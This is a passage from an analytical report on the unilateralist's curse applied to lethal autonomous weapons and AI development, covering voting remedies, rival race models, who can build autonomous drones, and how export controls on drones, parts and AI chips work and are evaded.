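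Finally, actors can defer to a shared decision while keeping their own opinions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias, because the project would no longer depend on whoever was most optimistic. But that would leave a single decider, with all the dangers of concentration. A majority vote avoids this. If five actors vote on the harmful project, a majority approves it only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of the five would go ahead alone. Voting also avoids the bias of a veto, since a good project with a value of +1 wins the vote 97% of the time.

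A vote requires deciding who should take part. If only able actors vote, the electorate leaves out anyone who thought the project so bad that they never learned how to carry it out. For autonomous weapons, only states with weapons programmes would vote, which would exclude states that had decided against having one. A state may also vote and then build the weapons after losing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be good reasons to exclude such a state from the vote, but excluding it would not reduce its ability to build them.

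Existing institutions can somewhat reduce the risk that one actor goes ahead alone. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combines DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. National laws help less when any country can carry out the project, because the country with the most favorable view of it will probably permit it.

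The 2013 version of the paper raises the worry that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful. If any boss can destroy a criminal cartel by leaving, the public is better off when each boss acts on their own judgement. Similarly, a few AI companies that agreed never to act without one another might reduce the risk of one company acting alone but gain more control over everyone else.

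### Shared mistakes and unequal actors

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the actors' errors are independent. Weapons designers in different countries read the same journals, and AI companies hire from the same universities and watch the same benchmarks. If ten actors all made the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance that somebody carried out the harmful project would be 16% instead of 82%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would be about 54%. Correlated errors therefore make the number of actors matter less than the formula suggests, but they also make it more likely that all the actors are wrong together.

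Actors' errors may also lean in one direction. If actors are too optimistic about their own projects, even a lone actor is dangerous. If they are too pessimistic, the unilateralist's curse may partly offset their pessimism when there are only a few of them. With enough actors, someone will eventually go ahead with a harmful project, unless errors large enough to make it look worthwhile are impossible.

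The formula also gives every actor the same p. If each actor has its own probability of going ahead, then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose nine cautious actors each have a 2% chance of building a weapon and one reckless actor has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 67%. A rule that stops all nine cautious actors reduces this only to 60%, while stopping the reckless one alone reduces it to 17%. A rule that mainly binds law-abiding actors may therefore reduce the risk very little, even if it stops most of the potential builders.

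### Rivals

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is acting for the common good, but acknowledge that self-interest can also lead to a bad result. A government may correctly judge that a weapon would benefit it but harm the world. The formula still applies to such governments if their choices are independent, but p then includes the chance that they want the weapon despite the harm. Advising them to be more modest about their judgement will not change their minds.

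But rivals' choices are seldom independent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two actors to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, an actor that believes its rival's safety measures are weaker than its own has more reason to race the more it fears catastrophe, because it wants to build the AI first. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different, because the actor goes ahead based on what it expects its rival to do. Two actors are therefore enough to produce a race, so cutting the number of builders from ten to two might not prevent one.

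Self-interest can also lead to restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could develop AI far more capable than people. In one of its four scenarios, both states find it rational to pause. In another, both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will race while it waits. An agreement that both could verify would help most in that second case. These papers show what rivals would do under particular assumptions, such as the 2026 model's 15% risk of catastrophe, but not which situation real governments are in.

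### Do rational actors escape the curse?

The curse applies to actors that follow their own estimates alone, and some critics argue that rational actors would not do this. Suppose that half of all projects are harmful, that mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and that each of fifteen actors privately judges a project correctly 75% of the time. If each actor follows its own judgment, a harmful project goes ahead nearly 99% of the time.

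An actor's choice matters only if the other fourteen decline. If they decline because their verdicts are unfavourable, a favourable verdict is almost certainly wrong, so a rational actor with one should decline too. But the others can reason in the same way, and if everyone declines whatever their verdict, their declining is no longer evidence that the favourable verdict is wrong. Game theorists who study juries have found that the stable solution is for actors to choose partly at random. In this example, an actor with a favourable verdict goes ahead only about 15% of the time.

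A harmful project then goes ahead about 43% of the time, down from 99%, but the actors also fail to carry out a good project about 18% of the time. A majority vote would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time, so a joint decision is much more reliable than relying on each actor's rationality. The actors also need to know roughly how many others there are and how they reason, which is difficult when weapons programmes are secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors could manage the curse, but think that real people would usually find the calculation too hard.

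### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have mostly done good historically. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the habit of conforming already discourage people from acting alone, and the essay warns that a general principle of conformity would discourage them further.

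Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their 2013 paper. They write that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument. They reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse, by producing more of it, brought them closer to the right amount. In that case, removing the curse today would help only if the old hostility has faded, which they think has probably happened in science.

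They also suggest that humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of centuries of risky innovation were linked, they were more like one large bet than thousands of separate ones, so the mostly good results would not show that taking the risks was wise.

The objection is weaker for weapons than for science or politics. Even the essay accepts that sharing weapons technology needs particular caution, although it describes the harms as already well understood and says that well-meaning people acting alone play only a minor part. A reader replied that past inventors mostly changed *when* something appeared, while some new technologies could do irreversible damage. The essay also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false. He is an odd example of the value of going ahead alone, because he helped by refusing to treat the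 warning as real, which is closer to what an independent approver does.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks that society often manages the curse already. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on even if others would not. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs and the drug needs several more approvals before anyone can sell it.

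Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thinks future AI belongs to all three groups. Small autonomous weapons are clearly both poorly regulated and new. A workshop that fits attack software to a drone doesn't have to pass anything like a drug trial before someone can use the weapon.

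## Who can build lethal autonomous weapons today?

There is no reliable count of the actors able to build autonomous weapons, but a rough estimate is possible from researchers' counts of the states and armed groups that have drones and from detailed evidence about a few autonomous weapons. The estimate depends mostly on how well the weapon has to work.

A *crude* autonomous weapon attacks whatever its software identifies as a target, and it may well attack the wrong thing or miss. A *reliable* one nearly always hits what its users intended. In a *coordinated swarm*, the drones divide the targets among themselves.

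| Weapon | States | Companies | Armed groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | Probably over 100 | Probably hundreds | Some, but nobody knows how many |
| Reliable against missiles or aircraft | About 10 to 20 | Dozens, mostly suppliers to those states | Probably none |
| Reliable in a city full of civilians | None has shown publicly that it can | None has shown publicly that it can | Almost certainly none |
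| Coordinated swarm of dozens or more | Probably fewer than 10 | A few | Probably none |

These figures are judgements, and the ones for companies are the least certain.

### States with armed drones

The closest available substitute for a count of states that can build lethal autonomous weapons is a count of states that have armed drones, though people control most of these drones. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that 48 states operated large, reusable armed drones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, in March 2025. Its later list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), names 54 states as of November 2026 and eight more that are close to operating them. ("MALE" stands for medium altitude, long endurance.) Turkey is now the main exporter and has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021.

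The Australian Army Research Centre gives a much higher figure of 118 states with armed military drones. Much of the difference is probably because Drone Wars UK leaves out one-way attack drones, which explode on impact and are usually much cheaper.

A state can own armed drones without being able to build autonomous ones. The Maldives is on the list of 54 because it bought three Bayraktars to patrol its waters. In eastern Libya, contractors probably fly the drones, since the local army isn't known to have the expertise. South Korea has guns that can find and fire at people, but it is only on the list of states close to having armed drones.

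The estimate of over 100 states assumes that a state with armed drones of any kind could add software that chooses targets, or hire someone to do it. This is plausible for small one-way drones but much less so for a drone like the Reaper, because the buyer would probably need the manufacturer's help to change the software.

### Autonomy before the war in Ukraine

Several states have made weapons with some autonomy for decades. These include the naval guns of the 1970s and systems that protect tanks by automatically shooting down incoming rockets, such as Russia's Arena, Israel's Trophy and Germany's AMAP-ADS. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is an early *loitering munition*, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

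The United States, Russia, Israel, Germany and South Korea have long experience with lethal autonomous weapons. Turkey and Ukraine have more recent experience, and China, France and Britain have arms industries of similar strength. Other countries with advanced arms industries could bring the total from these ten to about twenty.

These older weapons are reliable partly because their targets are easy to recognize. An incoming missile is very fast and doesn't look much like anything else, and a radar can be detected by its transmissions. It is much harder for software to tell a soldier from a civilian in a city street, or a soldier fighting from one trying to surrender.

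The first well-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people concerned Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that pro-government forces there had used drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons and said it could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a robot had killed someone autonomously for the first time.

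The panel did not say that the Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets in that attack, or that it had killed anyone. The weapon's manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to order each strike. The dispute remains unresolved because investigators can infer from a Kargu-2 found at the scene what it might have done, but not which mode it was in.

### Why autonomous weapons are hard to count

How many actors can build lethal autonomous weapons depends heavily on the definition. Some definitions include landmines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim, so most of the world's armies have had autonomous weapons for generations by that standard. France has used a much narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous weapon can change its own rules of operation. Hardly any existing weapon would meet it. The characterisation that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 falls between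 these.

Autonomy can be a software setting, so the number of autonomous weapons can change without anyone building a new one. An operator might choose every target for a drone this week, and after a software update the same drone might choose its own targets next week.

Anews points out that even after an attack, public information doesn't always show how far people were involved. Investigators usually need the wreckage, and they learn most from it when they can still read its software.

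### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI in their drones, but people still choose most targets. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the two armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target its operator has already selected. The drone can then complete the attack even if jamming cuts its radio link.

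This limited autonomy seems to help a great deal. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reported a finding by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, that drones with AI guidance often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. The saving is large because Ukraine's army uses so many drones. Army Technology (2026) put Ukraine's production in 2025 at four to five million drones, and Ukraine claims to have hit Russian targets with drones 819,737 times that year. Neither figure shows how many of the drones had any AI.

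Ukraine may have used drones that attacked without an operator as early as 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator" mode, with no connection to an operator and instructions to destroy whatever they found. The operators of piloted drones sent to look afterwards concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

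Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called this, "if true", the most concrete confirmation so far of a machine killing someone on its own decision. The caution is reasonable because Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv also noted that nobody had released footage or other proof, and that the deaths were inferred from how the area looked afterwards.

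The same article describes the test as a one-off, because Ukrainian rules effectively require a person to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukho of a Ukrainian drone regiment said his soldiers use drones that can lock on and steer themselves for the last few metres, but none that pick targets alone. But the government has continued testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and there are no reports of deaths.

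In June 2025, Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop AI drones that had not yet transformed the fighting. By April 2026, Bondar had concluded in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found enough computing power to recognise targets but no equipment through which an operator could control them. The drones also flew in groups and apparently used painted markings to keep track of one another.

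The best-documented autonomous attack took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and choose the exact target there itself, most likely a propane tank. Before reaching the station, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

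The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them. The software was not encrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of objects the drone would attack.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russia's weapons. Nvidia confirmed that its computers were in two recovered drones that the newspaper had photographed, but neither was the drone that killed the three people. The evidence would be much weaker if the Russian engineers had encrypted the software, and they may encrypt it in future drones.

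Whether this drone meets the CCW group's characterisation is also arguable. People had picked out the gas station, but the characterisation is based on what a weapon can do, and a drone that can find a propane tank at one gas station can presumably find one at another.

Attacks like this are still a small part of the war. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described AI in the sector as still "mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning a person has to start or approve each attack. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported that, after the CCW's conference later in the year, activists knew of some cases of armed drones choosing their own targets in war zones but no widespread use. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on technology, said in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare,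 expert says* (2026) that it was only a matter of time before Russia's long-range Shahed drones also used AI to identify targets.

### Money, skill and scale

A crude autonomous weapon is cheap to build. The Nvidia computers in some Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely, which weakens export controls.

Finished weapons can be cheap too. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which bring down other drones, cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 20 Ukrainian companies work on these drones and together made 100,000 in a year. The council says the drones succeed more than 60% of the time, and President Zelensky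 has given a figure of 68%, but both figures are claims by the government that uses the drones.

At least one of these interceptors can detect, track and pursue a drone by itself, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026). Kokhanovskyy is also working on automatic interceptors, but the same Ukrainian rules apply to them. His company is therefore probably able and willing to build an autonomous weapon, but it is not permitted to let the weapon strike on its own. A government that is losing a war could quickly lift that restriction.

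A builder also doesn't need a large organisation at the start. CSIS traces the Molniya drone to civilian engineers and volunteers working at what Bondar calls the "garage" level. The Russian state funded and mass-produced the design only after it had proved effective in combat. Bondar also finds that Russia isn't competing to build frontier AI, and that its progress comes from putting narrow machine-learning functions into drones. Limits on frontier models would have done little to prevent that progress.

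Reliability is much harder to achieve, because it takes varied data and repeated testing. Bondar found that the Russian companies that do best with AI sell to both civilian and military customers, which gives them more data and lets them keep retraining their software. The Ukrainian systems in her earlier research were trained on classified battlefield data that few others could get. Software that works may also fail a couple of months later because the other side adapts. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, people have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

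Swarms are harder still to build. Ukraine has used three AI drones in combat that decided among themselves when and how to attack, according to Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025). A mistake in assigning targets would waste one or two drones in a group that small, but a swarm of several hundred would have to cope with losses, jamming and collisions while avoiding attacks on the same target. No state has publicly shown that it can do this in combat.

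Building thousands of weapons also takes factories, suppliers and trained crews, even if each weapon is crude. Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukraine's top defense market segments more than doubled to $6.8 Billion* that a small group of medium and large manufacturers makes most of the output in the parts of Ukraine's defence industry that KSE Institute studied, and that production has recently become more concentrated. So the number of actors able to build one autonomous weapon may be growing while the number able to build enough to win a battle stays small. Unilateral risk is greatest for single weapons or small batches, while concentration risk is greatest for whole fleets.

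### Armed robots on the ground

Ground robots are further from autonomy than drones. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with armed ground robots and drones instead of infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. Ground robots have to cross mud, ditches and rubble that drones fly over. Fixed guns like those in South Korea avoid this problem.

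Some people have mounted weapons on robots sold for general work. A four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics appeared at a trade show in 2021 with a rifle mounted on it. Chinese soldiers brought a similar armed robot to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and that same year an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for less than $10,000. All of these relied on a human operator. Several other robot makers have promised not to arm their products, but their promises don't prevent customers from adding weapons themselves.

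Mounting a weapon on a robot takes much less skill than getting the robot to choose targets well, which requires the same kind of software a drone would need. For most attackers, a small drone is also cheaper and faster than a walking robot. This may be why armed commercial robots are still seen mostly in demonstrations, though that could change as robots improve and more people own them.

### Armed groups and individuals

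More than 65 non-state actors have drones, according to *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies. This is only a proxy for how many can build lethal autonomous weapons, since it covers drones of any kind. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90% of drone attacks by such groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

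Some of these groups can already do serious harm. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* attributes the attack to Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi armed group. Iran supports Kataib Hezbollah, so the group may have used a drone it couldn't build itself. Other groups capture weapons they can't make. In November 2024, the Somali group al-Shabaab seized a crashed Bayraktar drone.

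Individuals are even harder to count. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) found that domestic extremists are including drones in their attack plots and taking ideas from the battlefield. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that changes in drone warfare in Ukraine continue to lower the barriers for violent extremists.

There is no confirmed public case of an armed group or an individual attacking with a drone that chose its own target. One likely reason is that they have had little need for autonomy. It is most useful to an army whose enemy jams its radio links and hunts its pilots, while a group attacking an undefended building can steer the drone there remotely. The need will grow as more police forces and armies buy jammers.

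These groups may also acquire the skills sooner than expected. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and came down largely intact, with readable software on board. Ukrainian investigators found those drones, but an armed group in another war could find similar ones and copy the software. A group that wants to kill civilians also does not need reliable weapons, and reliability is what even Russia has not mastered.

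## Can controls on exports, parts and chips keep the number of builders small?

Few of the states and groups with armed drones make every part themselves. The Maldives bought its drones complete, and Russia fits American computers to some of its own drones. If a government can't persuade these states and groups to hold back, it can use supply controls to try to cut off what they need.

### How a supply control works

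A government first lists the goods, software and know-how it wants to restrict. It often defines them by performance, such as how far a drone can fly or how fast a chip can calculate, because a manufacturer could easily rename a product. Some governments add a *catch-all* rule, which covers unlisted goods if officials have told the exporter that the buyer may want them for a weapon.

Anyone who wants to export a listed item must apply for a licence and state what the item is, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a promise not to resell. After delivery, they may carry out end-use checks to see whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. Exporters who lie or ship without a licence risk prosecution. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* reports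 that the defendant faces up to 50 years in prison if convicted.

A buyer can evade a control in three ways. It can buy from a supplier whose government does not apply the control. It can have a front company buy the goods in a third country and send them on, which is called *diversion*. Or it can make a substitute at home, which usually takes longest but frees the buyer from the control permanently.

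The unilateralist's curse applies to suppliers as well as builders, because a buyer needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose each supplier refuses a buyer 90% of the time. With one supplier, the buyer goes without 90% of the time. With five who decide independently, that falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Suppliers also differ in how strict they are. If one of the five refuses only 10% of the time, the buyer will get what it wants at least 90% of the time, however strict the other four are.

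### The missile and dual-use regimes

The main international control on large drones, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), began as a control on missiles. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and other uncrewed vehicles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement. Its 35 partner countries agree on common guidelines and apply them through their own laws.

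The most sensitive items, Category I, include complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Partners should refuse to export these except on "rare occasions", whatever the buyer wants them for, and should never export the factories that make them. When a partner sells one, the buyer's government must promise not to pass on the drone, or any copy of it, without the seller's consent. Partners have more discretion over Category II, which covers less sensitive items, including other drones with a range of at least 300 km. Partners also tell one another about sales they have refused, which should make it harder for a buyer refused by one partner to get the same item from another.

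The *Wassenaar Arrangement* similarly covers conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have civilian and military uses. Its members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself which exports to license.

The Category I thresholds measure payload and range, so they are a poor guide to autonomy. They cover a Reaper even if a person controls every strike, but a small quadcopter that chooses whom to attack falls far below them.

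Since 2017 the United States has asked its partners to relax the rules for some drones, arguing that foreign manufacturers were taking business from American ones. The MTCR changes its rules only by consensus. In July 2020 the US government acted on its own, announcing that it would treat certain Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. On 15 September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

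The second change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The think tank CSIS welcomed the change as overdue but called it "wholly insufficient" in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it later for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service.

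The change shows how much a voluntary regime depends on its largest members. Thirty-four other governments had agreed to the same guidelines, but none could stop the United States from interpreting them differently.

### What changed when China began selling armed drones

In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied which countries tried to get armed drones and which succeeded. They built a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 and tested whether security threats, type of government and desire for status made a difference. Threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation, because states that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

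From 1994 to 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in how likely they were to pursue and obtain armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. The three political scientists attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to buy, mainly for non-democracies.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), an essay republished in the magazine Majalla, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. In that period, the United States exported armed drones to only one country, France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

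The comparison with the years before 2011 is weaker than it looks, because only three countries had armed drones then, too few for a statistical test to show much about what kind of country obtains them. Other things besides supply also changed around 2011. For example, American drone strikes had made armed drones famous, so demand may have grown too.

Individual cases make the supply explanation more convincing. Horowitz and Schwartz wrote in Good Authority that the Obama administration refused requests for armed or advanced unarmed drones from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, and that all three then bought armed drones from China. China was not an MTCR partner, although it had agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It claimed that the models it exported fell just below the Category I thresholds. It also attached fewer conditions than the United States, whose policy from 2015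 required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful force against their own people.

The American refusals probably delayed these countries in getting armed drones and left them with worse ones, but did not stop them. Jordan was reportedly unhappy with its six Chinese drones and put them up for sale, according to Drone Wars UK. Iraq had received between four and eight by 2015, but an American military report suggested that crashes and poor maintenance had left only one working by 2019.

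Turkey then overtook China as the leading supplier. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, an American think tank, records 633 transfers of military drones of all kinds from 1995 to September 2023. From 2018 onward, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made about 45 of these sales (65%), China about 18 (26%) and the United States five or six (8%), even though the United States had relaxed its export rules in 2020. All six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

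Building a large drone domestically is harder than finding another seller. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing an armed drone, the Black Eagle, before cancelling it in 2022 and ordering Turkish ones. This fits the finding in *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) that a country's technological capacity affects which types of drone it obtains. But imports can help a buyer learn to build its own. Serbia and Pakistan said they would use Chinese drones to start their own programmes, according to *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*, a Bloomberg article excerpted on the University of Pennsylvania's website. Turkey has also signed a contract to build a factory in Kazakhstan where the two countries will jointly produce drones.

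The number of states with armed drones grew from three to 21 in nine years, and to 54 by November 2026 on Drone Wars UK's slightly different definition. The United States and Israel dominated the market before 2011 partly because nobody else had a good drone to sell, so the MTCR does not fully explain why few states had armed drones then. Once others had good drones to sell, the MTCR no longer kept the number small.

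A supplier also keeps some power over its buyers. At one point France needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers, and the United States can cut off spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that breaks its conditions. If every country bought from the same supplier, that supplier could restrain all of them, but its own government would decide who could fight with drones.

### Foreign parts in Russian drones

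Sanctions on Russia test whether controls can work on parts instead of whole weapons. *Authoritarian Learning*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports that Ukrainian forces still find Chinese-made navigation chips, optics and batteries in the wreckage of Russian drones. They have also found American parts, such as the Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

Parts found in wreckage prove that some get past a control. They don't show how many others never arrived, what Russia paid for those that did or how long it waited for them. A control could greatly hinder weapons production by making parts scarcer, more expensive or slower to arrive, even if it didn't keep any type of part out completely.

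A higher price alone is unlikely to make an army give up on AI guidance. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and an army needs eight of them to hit one target, so a hit costs $8,000. If a $300 computer on each drone reduces the number needed to two, which is close to what Kateryna Bondar found in Ukraine, a hit costs $2,600. If sanctions triple the price of the computer, a hit costs $3,800, which is still less than half the original cost. The computer's price would have to rise tenfold, to $3,000, before a hit cost $8,000 again.

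Sanctions on parts are more likely to limit the size of a fleet than to prevent someone from building a single autonomous weapon. A workshop that needs ten computers can buy them from a reseller, and customs officers are unlikely to notice, but a factory that makes 100,000 guided drones a year needs a reliable supplier of 100,000 computers a year.

Controls on drone exports would have to include China, the main supplier, which has roughly 80% of the global market. Ukraine was once the largest buyer of Mavic quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI, but it lost access after China imposed restrictions in September 2024, while Russia kept buying through front companies. Georgetown Security Studies Review also reports that China exported about $14.5 million worth of drones to Russia in 2023 and only about $200,000 worth to Ukraine. That imbalance predates the 2024 restrictions, and figures for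 direct exports probably miss drones that Ukraine bought through other countries.

Ukraine produced millions of drones in 2025 despite losing access to its preferred quadcopter, though a wider Chinese ban on motors, batteries and cameras might have hurt production much more. Export controls can also concentrate power if they let China choose which side in a war gets enough parts.

### American controls on AI chips

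Advanced AI chips are easier to control than drone parts because a frontier developer needs so many of them and Nvidia dominates the market. Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that training a frontier model currently requires "many thousands of advanced chips". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, and such a halt would depend on being able to control chips.

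The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, but has repeatedly changed which ones it allows. According to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, then permitted some that August. Since February 2026 it has allowed small quantities of the more powerful H200 to be exported to named Chinese customers. These sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, and the company said it was practically shut out of China's data-centre computing market.

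Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this large gap in the controls.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million TPP, roughly the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Linked data centres count as one, and operators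 have to find out who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, but not systems that generate text or images.

The limit is low enough to catch a frontier training run, which uses many thousands of chips, but smaller customers can keep renting. However, a fixed limit on hardware becomes looser as software improves. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then three years from now 750 chips will be able to do what takes 6,000 today.

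The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they are doing. So the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train a frontier model but hardly restrains the American companies that can already do so.

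### Smuggled chips

American prosecutors have described how people get chips past the controls. In October 2026, officers arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say he told manufacturers his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not need a licence at the time, and then had freight companies send them on to China. No court has yet decided whether the charges are true.

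The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be roughly 8,500 chips, more than eleven times the new limit for rented computing. The real number could be quite different because the alleged shipments also included older A100 chips.

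In a larger case, one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, among other charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun was a contractor linked to the American server manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors put the value of the technology in the scheme at about $2.5 billion. They say in the indictment that Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US official's inspection because the real ones, which were supposed to be in storage, had already gone to China.

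An end-use check works only if the inspector can recognise what is there, and governments can't afford many inspectors. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 that follow the same route through shell companies and false paperwork, and says the agency responsible is underfunded. Prosecutions don't show how much smuggling goes undetected, but these cases alone could involve tens of thousands of chips, enough to train a frontier model if one developer obtained them.

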